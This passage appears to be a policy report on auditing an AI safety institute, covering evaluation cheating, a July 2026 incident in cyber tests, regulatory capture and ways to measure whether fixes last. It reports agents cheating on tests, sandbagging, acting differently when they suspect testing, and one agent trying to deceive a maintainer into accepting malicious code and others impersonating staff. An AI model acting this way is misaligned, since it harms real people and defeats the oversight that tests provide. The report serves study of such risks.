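These are attempts, and failed attempts don't inflate scores. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that staff review transcripts by hand for every capability test the institute publishes, and that they know of no successful cheating in those results. That is somewhat reassuring, but undetected cheating would leave the same record. The institute also found that asking the models didn't help much, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong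 less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

An auditor should therefore seek more evidence than a model's own account or the institute's statement that it checks for cheating. It would be better to have an expert read a random sample of the transcripts that the institute cleared. The auditor can also ask how many results the institute has had to discard, because cheating can invalidate a whole test. UK AISI cites METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

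### The incident of July 2026

A week after announcing its findings on cheating, the institute discovered that agents in its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. It had been comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses for these tests. Agents based on seven different models tried to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the unsanctioned action occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused it. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

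The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off developers' filters against misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. The mistake made the test less safe. It also made the test less valid, because failing a task that seems impossible reveals little about a model's skill. Agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain what happened.

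The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and within about an hour staff had stopped all the runs. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, with a technical report. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. The institute was then able to resume most of its testing.

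The pause lasted about two months, during which developers continued to release models. The institute continued some of its work, and on 28 September it published results for GPT-6 Astra from a simulation. An auditor should still ask which models missed a cyber test because of the pause, and whether ministers knew.

### What 122 runs can show

Unsanctioned action occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8.2%. Suppose the institute had stopped after 20 independent runs, each with that chance of an incident. Each run would have had a 91.8% chance of passing without one, so the testers would have had about an 18% chance (0.918^20) of seeing no incidents at all.

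However, the 8.2% figure combines results from seven models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to the company's own model, Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Chance of seeing none in 20 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 1% |
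| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 56% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Not meaningful |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 18% |

Twenty runs would almost certainly have exposed the problem in Mythos 5 but would more likely than not have missed it in GPT-5.6 Sol, so the pooled figure describes neither model well.

The other five models may still misbehave, even though the institute recorded zero cases. Under the statistical rule of three, something that never happens in *n* independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. At that rate, *n* clean runs in a row would have only about a 5% chance of happening. After 20 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%, and testers need about 300 clean runs to get the limit down to 1%. The five models had fewer than nine runs each on average, so any one of them could misbehave in a quarter of runs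 without the institute having seen it.

Even these figures are based on the assumption that the runs were independent, and some were not. Later agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left on the internet, so one bad run could make others more likely. The estimates are therefore less certain than they would be with the same number of independent runs. The rates also apply only to this set-up, with open internet access and filters off, and can't be used to estimate how often the public versions of these models would do the same.

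Auditors can use the rule of three in their own work. If an expert reads 60 randomly chosen transcripts that the institute has cleared and finds no cheating, the institute could still have missed cheating in up to about 5% of all the transcripts it cleared.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. It might also do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model seem safer than it is.

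Models can infer a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. An auditor can ask how often transcripts show a model discussing whether it is in a test, and whether the model's results change when testers make the setting more realistic. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, so an auditor can also ask which of them it now uses.

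The July incident shows the opposite danger. When investigators re-created the test in a simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real. An auditor who finds that an institute has dismissed a worrying result because "the model knew it was a test" should ask for better reasons.

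Experts can disagree about why models behave as they do even when they have studied the same incident. Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. Auditors can't settle that question in their report, but they should state whether the institute's conclusions depend on the answer.

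### Auditing the danger from the tests themselves

An institute's tests can create some of the risk it exists to reduce, so the audit should cover their safety. Other testers besides the UK institute have had this problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents involving its models. In October, after the UK institute had made its changes, agents in another organisation's test probed a research group's website and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

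Auditors now have a useful set of criteria in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three American bodies (NIST's AI centre, the NSA and CISA) published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices include checking that monitoring works, keeping evidence, and confirming that the agents are contained before restarting. They don't bind the British institute, and they came out after the July incident.

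An auditor can most fairly judge the July incident by the standards that existed at the time. The institute called its set-up common practice among testers. But Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that existing best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would have "almost certainly prevented" this incident and others like it. Both claims can be true if most testers weren't following the best advice. An auditor would want to know who at the institute had read that advice and why they hadn't followed it.

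The institute had also had an earlier warning, which it described in its cheating report of 21 July. Staff had accidentally made a cyber test impossible to solve, and the model used the open internet to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The institute said it had since improved its security, but a few days later another test combined faulty instructions with open internet access and no live monitoring. The auditor should ask what managers decided after the first alert, because that would show more about how the institute handles risk than its written procedures would.

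The new controls also need checking, because the October announcement was the institute's own account of them. An auditor could ask staff to plant a harmless forbidden action in a practice run, then time how long the monitoring takes to flag it. The files of tests since October should show who approved internet access and why, because the institute has promised to require staff to justify it.

An auditor would be wrong to recommend cutting off the internet in every test. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests, argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. Irregular has a commercial interest in running such tests, but the point is sound. A test without internet access could miss the abilities that matter most, so the auditor should look for evidence that the institute has weighed realism against safety in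 each case.

### What prompt disclosure tells an auditor

The institute published its account one week after the alert. It had already told GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place, and it contacted others who were affected. It also acknowledged failings, including that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. An auditor can count this in the managers' favour, as evidence that they were not trying to hide the problem.

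But disclosure does not prove good management. The activity went on for about three days before anyone noticed, and the institute wrote the main account itself. It promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. An auditor should find out whether both have happened, how widely the institute searched, and whether METR could see everything it asked for.

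If auditors count each reported incident as a failure, managers will have a reason to report fewer in future. Auditors should instead criticise the weak controls that allowed an incident, and be more suspicious of an institute that runs hundreds of risky tests and never reports an incident.

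## Checking whether the institute depends on developers and ministers

Even a valid test can mislead Parliament if someone outside the institute chose which models the institute tested or softened its findings. Developers control whether most institutes get access to a model before its release. Ministers control the institutes' budgets, senior appointments and much of what the institutes publish.

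A public body is captured when it serves the people it is supposed to scrutinise, or the politicians above it, rather than the public. Capture rarely involves bribes or even orders. A tester who hopes to get access to a company's next model in three months may call a weakness "moderate" when an outsider would call it "serious", perhaps without noticing. Asking staff whether they feel independent therefore won't reveal much, so the auditor has to look for patterns in the institute's decisions.

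### How dependence could affect the work

An institute that needs developers' permission to test their models will tend to test those of the companies that agree, although a company that refuses may have more to hide. Testers also know that the developer will read their report and then decide whether to give them access again. They may agree to publish a weakness only after the developer has fixed it and launched the model. This delay is often sensible, but it also spares the company bad publicity on launch day.

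Ministers have different interests from developers. A government that wants a developer to invest in the country may not welcome a damning report on the developer's latest model. The British government signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Ministers might also steer an institute towards testing a rival country's models, or delay a report until after a summit. But pressure can make findings more alarming, for instance when ministers want support for a new law. An institute that wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate too, so auditors should look for both overstated and understated risks.

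### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such ties matter comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Plants often paid less for a report than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

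The researchers worked with the state regulator and studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, into a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
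- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below that limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new system polluted less by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

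Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the old arrangement was a bigger problem than a few dishonest firms. The problem existed even though Gujarat barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and its regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An AI institute's written policy on conflicts of interest is therefore weak evidence that it has no such conflicts.

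The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### How far the comparison holds

In this comparison, the AI institute corresponds to the pollution auditor and the developer to the factory. The biggest difference is that taxpayers fund the institutes, so they already have something like Gujarat's central fund. A developer may also want an accurate private report more than a factory did, because the British and American institutes can't fine it and it would rather hear about a weakness from them than from criminals. But published reports can embarrass a company in front of customers and investors, so auditors should expect more distortion in what an institute publishes than in what it tells the developer.

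Access to models could have some of the same effect on AI institutes as fees had on auditors in Gujarat. A factory could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and a developer can stop sharing models with a strict institute and cite someone else's tests. Duflo and colleagues also mention a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. An AI institute could lose access to the next model, which only a few companies can supply.

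Jobs also tie institutes to developers, because both recruit from the same small group of people and developers pay more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with attracting top technical people despite its lower salaries. Many of them will leave eventually, and a developer is an obvious place to go. The Gujarat experiment did not examine auditors' careers, so it can't show how much this matters.

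The experiment gives auditors good reason to check an institute for bias, and some methods for doing so, but they can't use it to predict how much bias they will find.

### Britain's loss of early access

In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the UK institute received early access to recent leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). By 9 September Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) described this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

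On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's report. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

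Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the gap between the two newspaper reports. But if the institute couldn't test Mythos 5.1 until the White House relented, it waited at least 32 days for that model. An auditor should count the days separately for each model, using the institute's own log.

Anthropic's decision was probably at least partly the US government's. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An auditor could easily mistake the decision for retaliation, because it came a month after the institute published its account of Mythos 5's misbehaviour on 4 August.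 The UK institute depends on a foreign government as well as on developers, so the auditor should record which of them was responsible for each refusal.

### What MPs proposed in November

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a hearing on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report. The witnesses included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, representatives of four large developers, and the institute itself, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

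The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report from the inquiry, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. One is the lack of legal powers to obtain models. The MPs pointed out that under voluntary cooperation, nobody can guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a developer will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about safety. Other gaps include the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims, no power to halt a release, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

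The committee made recommendations on each gap and suggested that Britain may need five kinds of remedy:

- laws and regulations aimed at known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches
- criminal penalties for using models to do harm
- an international convention on AI safety.

MPs argued that none of these would be enough alone, and asked the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. They also want to protect and strengthen voluntary cooperation rather than replace it with legislation. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called in September for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

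### Voluntary access or legal powers

Voluntary agreements have advantages. An institute can sign one in weeks, while a law may take years. Developers who trust the testers may give them things that are difficult to specify in law, such as help from engineers or an unfinished version of a model. A company that resents a law might hand over only what it requires. eWEEK points out that any legal requirement would have to define whether tests cover only the basic model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. That definition could be out of date within a year. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a similar debate about whether to create a regulator soon or wait because the science of AI safety is still young.

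The case for legal powers is that developers won't always cooperate voluntarily. A developer has most reason to refuse a test when it expects bad results or is racing a competitor to launch, and those are the tests the public most needs. Voluntary access is also unfair to companies that cooperate, because they risk delays and criticism that a rival can avoid by refusing. Testers who can't lose access also have less reason to hold back criticism. The EU AI Office already has such powers, so a comparison with Britain should be possible in a few years.

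A law would not guarantee accurate reports or cover every model. Audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and the state could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity if it failed to submit one, yet the reports were often false. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also acknowledged that Britain has little power over foreign companies. A law requiring tests before a model's release in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic had released it only to American organisations.

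It seems best to keep the voluntary agreements for early and detailed access, and to add a narrow legal power for when a developer refuses to share a model it plans to sell in Britain. Auditors would not normally recommend such a law, but they can tell Parliament how often voluntary access failed, for which models and why. MPs need this information to decide sensibly.

### Political control of the American centre

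In September President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An auditor more urgently needs to know how much control the White House has over the centre.

The centre has had little stable leadership this year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement left after three months, according to CyberScoop's *CAISI*. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, so it would struggle to replace even a few senior people.

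On 12 October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the three would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

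These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the plan may have an innocent purpose. A White House official attributed it to problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported that some people also think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry.

Auditors should pay particular attention to Cairncross's role, because his office asked developers to withhold models from Britain. If the plan goes ahead, he would help supervise the American testers while his office also influenced whether British testers could check their results. The plan could also make auditing harder, since Kratsios's office declined to meet GAO's auditors in 2025. Auditors should ask early where the three officials will keep their records.

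The centre has also stopped publishing its test findings, reportedly under orders. It still publishes guidance, including its November draft on uplift studies, so a staff shortage probably doesn't fully explain the change. The auditor should find out who gave the order, whether it applies to every developer, and whether the results still reach the agencies that need them.

### Tests an auditor can run

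Most of the evidence should be in the institute's logs, contracts, emails and personnel files.

| What to measure | Possible sign of capture | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major releases that the institute saw before launch | It skips a company's riskiest models to stay on good terms | Another government blocked access |
| Days of access before launch | Testers accept deadlines too short for a proper test | The developer finished late and gave all testers the same notice |
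| Requests that developers refused | Staff stop asking for anything a developer might refuse | The developer gave a specific security reason and a later date |
| Edits to draft reports by developers or ministers | Conclusions become milder without new evidence | The edits correct facts or remove instructions for an attack |
| Findings withheld | Withheld findings are worse than published ones | The developer is still fixing the weakness |
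| Staff moves and recusals | Someone tests a company's model while discussing a job there | The person declared the talks and a colleague took over |

The auditor should compile the list of major releases from public announcements, because an institute that compiled its own could raise its score by leaving out models it never had access to. The auditor should also tell Parliament if one company made most of the releases the institute missed, because the overall share can hide this. An institute with access to 18 of 24 major releases would score a respectable 75%, even if one company made five of the six it missed.

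An auditor who counts days of access also needs to record how much the testers could see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends a shared scale for this. It runs from black-box access, where testers can only send requests to a model and read its answers, through grey-box access to white-box access, where they can inspect the model's internal workings. Two weeks of white-box access may be more useful than two months of black-box access.

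Refusals are harder to interpret. If developers have refused none of an institute's requests in two years, the two may have excellent relations, or staff may have learned not to make requests that would be refused. The auditor can interview testers privately about what they wanted to request but didn't, and why.

The auditor can check whether testers are lenient with some companies by comparing the institute's severity ratings for models it needs a developer's permission to test with its ratings for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An institute has much less to lose by criticising open-weight models. Outside experts could rate the severity of 60 weaknesses from 1 to 10 without knowing which company made each model or how the institute had rated each weakness. The averages below are invented.

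| | Institute's rating | Outside experts' rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weaknesses in models that need permission | 5.1 | 6.6 | −1.5 |
| 30 weaknesses in open-weight models | 6.4 | 6.5 | −0.1 |

Here the institute agrees with the experts about open-weight models but rates weaknesses 1.5 points lower than they do in models it needs permission to test. If the differences for individual weaknesses have a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone would produce a gap this large between the groups less than 1% of the time. That still wouldn't prove bias, because the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and block accounts, which may have given the institute good reason to consider those weaknesses less serious. The auditor should check whether testers wrote down that reason at the time.

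The auditor can also look for the pattern the researchers noticed in Gujarat, where false readings clustered just below the legal limit. An AI institute may have a similar threshold, such as a severity score above which it must brief ministers. If many scores fall just below that threshold, particularly for one developer, the auditor should have outside experts rescore those cases.

To check staff moves for conflicts of interest, the auditor can compare the dates of job negotiations and departures with the dates of test assignments. American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job, and British civil servants may need permission for some jobs after they leave. Moves between institutes and developers are not a problem in themselves, because someone who has worked for a developer knows where weaknesses tend to be, and a former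 tester may make a company more careful. But if an institute regularly hires from developers and has never recorded a recusal, its staff are probably not declaring their conflicts.

### Telling capture from ordinary caution

Many decisions that look suspicious have a good explanation, so an auditor should be slow to allege capture over one delayed report or one friendly email. The case is much stronger when several signs suggest capture and they follow a threat or a request. Suppose a developer complains about a harsh draft and hints that it may not share its next model. The institute then lowers the severity rating without new tests, drops the finding from its public report, and keeps no record of why. An auditor could reasonably call that capture even if everyone involved denied it.

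If a minister delays a report for three months on written security advice and then publishes it in full, the delay was probably legitimate. Auditors should question a delay much more closely if it has lasted a year with no stated reason and the government has meanwhile announced a deal with the company concerned.

Access figures can also mislead if auditors treat them as a score. An institute that publishes a serious finding and then loses access to the developer's next model will have a worse record on access than one that kept quiet about a similar finding. The first institute has shown more independence, and the auditor should say so in the report. Otherwise managers will learn to protect their access figures by avoiding arguments with developers.

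## Estimating how much risk the institute's work removed

An institute with sound tests and no sign of capture may still have made little difference. Estimating how much risk it removed is the hardest part of the audit, and neither the British nor the American institute appears to have published an estimate. But both institutes and the developers have made claims about tests, weaknesses and fixes, so an auditor can start by checking how much each claim covers.

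### What institutes and developers claim

In the theory of change for model testing, the institute gets a model (link 1), tests it well (2), finds a weakness (3) and reports it (4). The developer then acts on the report (5), the fix holds (6), and harm becomes less likely (7).

DSIT (2026) stated in its annual report for 2025-26 that the UK institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and named the publication of a report on AI trends as a key achievement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the same annual report for their figure of dozens of weaknesses. The department's only indicator of whether technology is safe and trusted is the share of adults who report potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share fell from 68% to 66% between 2024 and 2025, but the institute's work, such as looking for ways to get weapons advice from a chatbot, has almost no influence on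 it.

Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse, and that the institute's work with developers had led to "concrete mitigations". He did not give the number of fixes. He also mentioned an exercise with the security company Gray Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. This figure seems to count successful attacks in a public competition, many of which would have exploited the same flaw, so an auditor should not add it to the "dozens".

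OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work in September 2025. OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could, about half the time, take over the computer systems it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also received more than a dozen reports from the UK institute about its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led to changes. Anthropic described several ways the two institutes had got past the filters that screen Claude's conversations for dangerous content. One attack led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

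These accounts are the best public evidence that developers act on what the institutes tell them. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and both benefit from looking cooperative. An auditor would want the full list of reports, including those that led to no action.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. In tests from April 2024, the institute had found that even basic attacks worked on publicly available models (AI Security Institute, 2024), so the best safeguards seem to have improved. But its testers have defeated the safeguards of every system they have tested.

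A comparison of two models is weak evidence about the rest, and the institute itself calls progress uneven. For one model, an expert needed five hours to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. The institute also attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money developers put into them. Developers may have made some of that effort in response to its reports, but the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours between the two models can't show how much.

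| Claim | Who makes it | Furthest link it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of more than 30 advanced models | DSIT | 2, without showing that the tests were good |
| Use of early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable to identify risks | A minister in the House of Lords | 3 |
| Dozens of weaknesses, and some mitigations | Beaumont | 5, without a count of fixes |
| A fix for two flaws within one business day | OpenAI | 5 |
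| A redesign of Claude's safeguards | Anthropic | 5 |
| A rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours in the time an expert needs | AI Security Institute | Relevant to 7, without showing who caused it |

None of these claims comes with published results showing that a particular fix still worked months later. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits the country with "a key role" in fixing weaknesses before AI systems are widely used. To test that claim, an auditor needs evidence about whether the fixes lasted and what developers would have done without the institute.

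### Retesting the fixes

The simplest method is to repeat the original attacks. The auditor chooses a random sample of weaknesses that developers say they have fixed, and asks the institute or an outside expert to try each attack again on the current version of the model. This works if the institute kept a full record of the attack and can still use the model. Developers shouldn't know in advance which fixes the auditor will check.

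The main bias comes from retesting only the reported attack, which makes fixes look better than they are if the developer blocked that attack but left the underlying flaw. Testers should therefore also try a few variations, such as the same request in another language. They should choose the variations and a time limit beforehand, since a skilled tester with unlimited time will probably get past almost any safeguard.

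Some developers respond to a weakness by closing suspicious users' accounts. Testers often use special accounts that the developer never closes, so they could wrongly conclude that this fix had failed. They should retest it from an ordinary account, with permission from a senior person at the company.

### Checking what developers already knew

A developer might have made a lasting fix without the institute. Developers test their own models, pay outsiders to report flaws and keep records of what they find. If a developer agrees, an auditor can search those records for each weakness the institute reported and check whether the developer already knew about it.

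The main source of bias is that developers control the evidence. A company that wants to look competent may claim that a vague entry, such as "model sometimes answers encoded questions", covers an attack it had never thought of. The auditor should count a weakness as already known only if a dated entry describes essentially the same attack. Ideally, two people would judge each match independently, without knowing which answer would help the institute.

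Even good records of whether a developer already knew about a weakness don't show whether the developer would have fixed it soon without the institute. A developer might have known about a weakness for a year and fixed it only because a government body complained, in which case the institute deserves credit for the fix. Or it might not have known about the weakness but been a week away from finding it. The auditor can partly address this by also recording whether the developer had scheduled a fix and whether anyone else reported the same weakness soon afterwards.

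### Comparing models

An auditor could also compare models that the institute tested with models it didn't. Serious harm is too rare to use as the measure, but the auditor could count the weaknesses that outside researchers find in the first three months after each release. The comparison works best when there are many similar models and the institute missed some for reasons unrelated to their safety. Otherwise selection will bias the comparison, for example because careful developers may be more willing to share their models.

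Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the UK institute's early access was interrupted for 17 days in autumn 2026. This offers only a limited natural experiment, because the interruption affected a handful of models and American officials wanted to test those models themselves during the delay. At best, a comparison would show what an early British test adds to an American one. An auditor could learn more from what the institute found once it regained access. If it found three serious weaknesses in a model that had been on sale for 17 days, customers had spent those days using a model with flaws that an earlier test might have caught.

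Institutes could create better comparisons by staggering their tests. Suppose an institute develops a new test for hijacked agents and wants to run it on 12 models, but has enough staff for only three each quarter. If it chose the order at random, it could compare the models it had tested with those still waiting, and every model would be tested within a year. If a model seems dangerous enough to need testing straight away, the institute should test it first and leave it out of the comparison.

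Staggering would probably make the new test look less useful than it is, because a company waiting for its turn may hear about the attack and fix the vulnerability early. With only 12 models, auditors could detect a large effect but would easily miss a moderate one.

### Tracing one fix at a time

An auditor can also examine in detail why a developer fixed a single weakness, a method social scientists call process tracing. The auditor lists the possible causes, such as the institute's report, the developer's own tests, a warning from an outside researcher, or an upgrade the developer had already planned. The auditor then works out what evidence each cause would have left.

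If engineers began work on the fix before the institute sent its report, the report didn't prompt it, but a later start doesn't prove that it did. Sometimes there is much stronger evidence, such as a note in which an engineer cites the report and describes using the institute's attack to test the fix. A quick fix can also be persuasive. OpenAI's fix within one business day is unlikely to have been a coincidence, whereas a fix that arrived six months later in a new model could have had several causes.

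This method suits an institute with dozens of reports rather than thousands, and it needs good records from both the institute and the developers. Its main bias comes from the choice of cases, because staff remember their successes and keep better notes on them. The auditor should therefore pick cases at random, and include some in which the developer did nothing.

### Mayne's contribution analysis

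These methods may still leave the auditor with partial and conflicting evidence. Around 2000, John Mayne, an evaluator who had worked for Canada's national audit office, proposed contribution analysis for such situations. An auditor using it asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme contributed to a result, and how important that contribution was, rather than how much of the result the programme caused.

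Evaluators start with the theory of change and other possible explanations for the result. They gather existing evidence and use it to write an account of how the programme made a difference. Next they look for the weakest points in that account, collect more evidence on them, and revise the account or abandon it. Mayne considered a claim of contribution reasonable if the theory made sense, the programme did what it planned, the expected steps happened, and other influences either mattered little or had a known role.

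The most obvious rival explanation for the stronger safeguards in the trends report is the developers' own research. OpenAI had introduced a new way of training models to reason about safety rules, and Anthropic had built filters that check both questions and answers. The auditor could ask when each company decided on these changes, what the institute had told it by then, and which details changed afterwards. If Anthropic had designed its filters before the institute first tested them, the institute couldn't take credit for the filters but might fairly take credit for some of the later improvements.

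Contribution analysis is the most practical way to combine evidence in a first audit, because it doesn't need many models or a control group. However, it is vulnerable to confirmation bias, because almost any institute can tell a plausible story about its own importance, and auditors who have spent months with its staff may come to believe it. One member of the audit team should therefore argue for the rival explanations. The method also doesn't produce a number, so an auditor who wants a cost per result still has to count fixes.

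### An invented example

In this invented example, an institute spends £24 million on model tests over two years and reports 90 weaknesses. Developers say they have fixed 60. The auditor retests a random sample of 30 of those and finds that 21 of the 30 fixes (70%) hold.

With only 30 retests, the share of fixes that hold is uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives a 95% range of 52% to 83%. This range is a little too wide because the formula doesn't account for the auditor having checked half of all the fixes. Applying the 70% rate from the retests to all 60 fixes gives about 42 that hold, or 47% of the 90 weaknesses.

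According to their records, the developers already knew about a third of the weaknesses behind those lasting fixes. Excluding these leaves 28 lasting fixes, or 31% of the 90, that are probably due to the institute.

| What the auditor counts | Number | Share of the 90 | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses the institute reported | 90 | 100% | £0.27 million |
| Fixes the developers claim | 60 | 67% | £0.40 million |
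| Lasting fixes | about 42 | 47% | £0.57 million |
| Lasting fixes of weaknesses that were new to the developer | about 28 | 31% | £0.86 million |

The cost per result more than triples from the first row to the last, although the institute's work and spending are the same. The last row is the closest to what taxpayers got for their money, but a press officer would be likely to quote the first because its cost per result is the lowest.

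The report should give a range as well as the estimate of £0.86 million per lasting fix. If the true share of fixes that hold is between 52% and 83%, the institute is responsible for between 21 and 33 lasting fixes, at £1.15 million to £0.72 million each. The auditor could remove this uncertainty by retesting the other 30 fixes, which would probably cost very little compared with £24 million.

The share that developers already knew about matters just as much, and the auditor can't settle it by running more tests. If it were half rather than a third, only 21 lasting fixes would be due to the institute, and each would cost £1.14 million.

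### Why a count of fixes doesn't measure harm

The 28 lasting fixes might have prevented a disaster or nothing at all. An attacker needs only one route past a model's safeguards, so closing 28 such routes may not reduce the risk much if others are just as easy to find.

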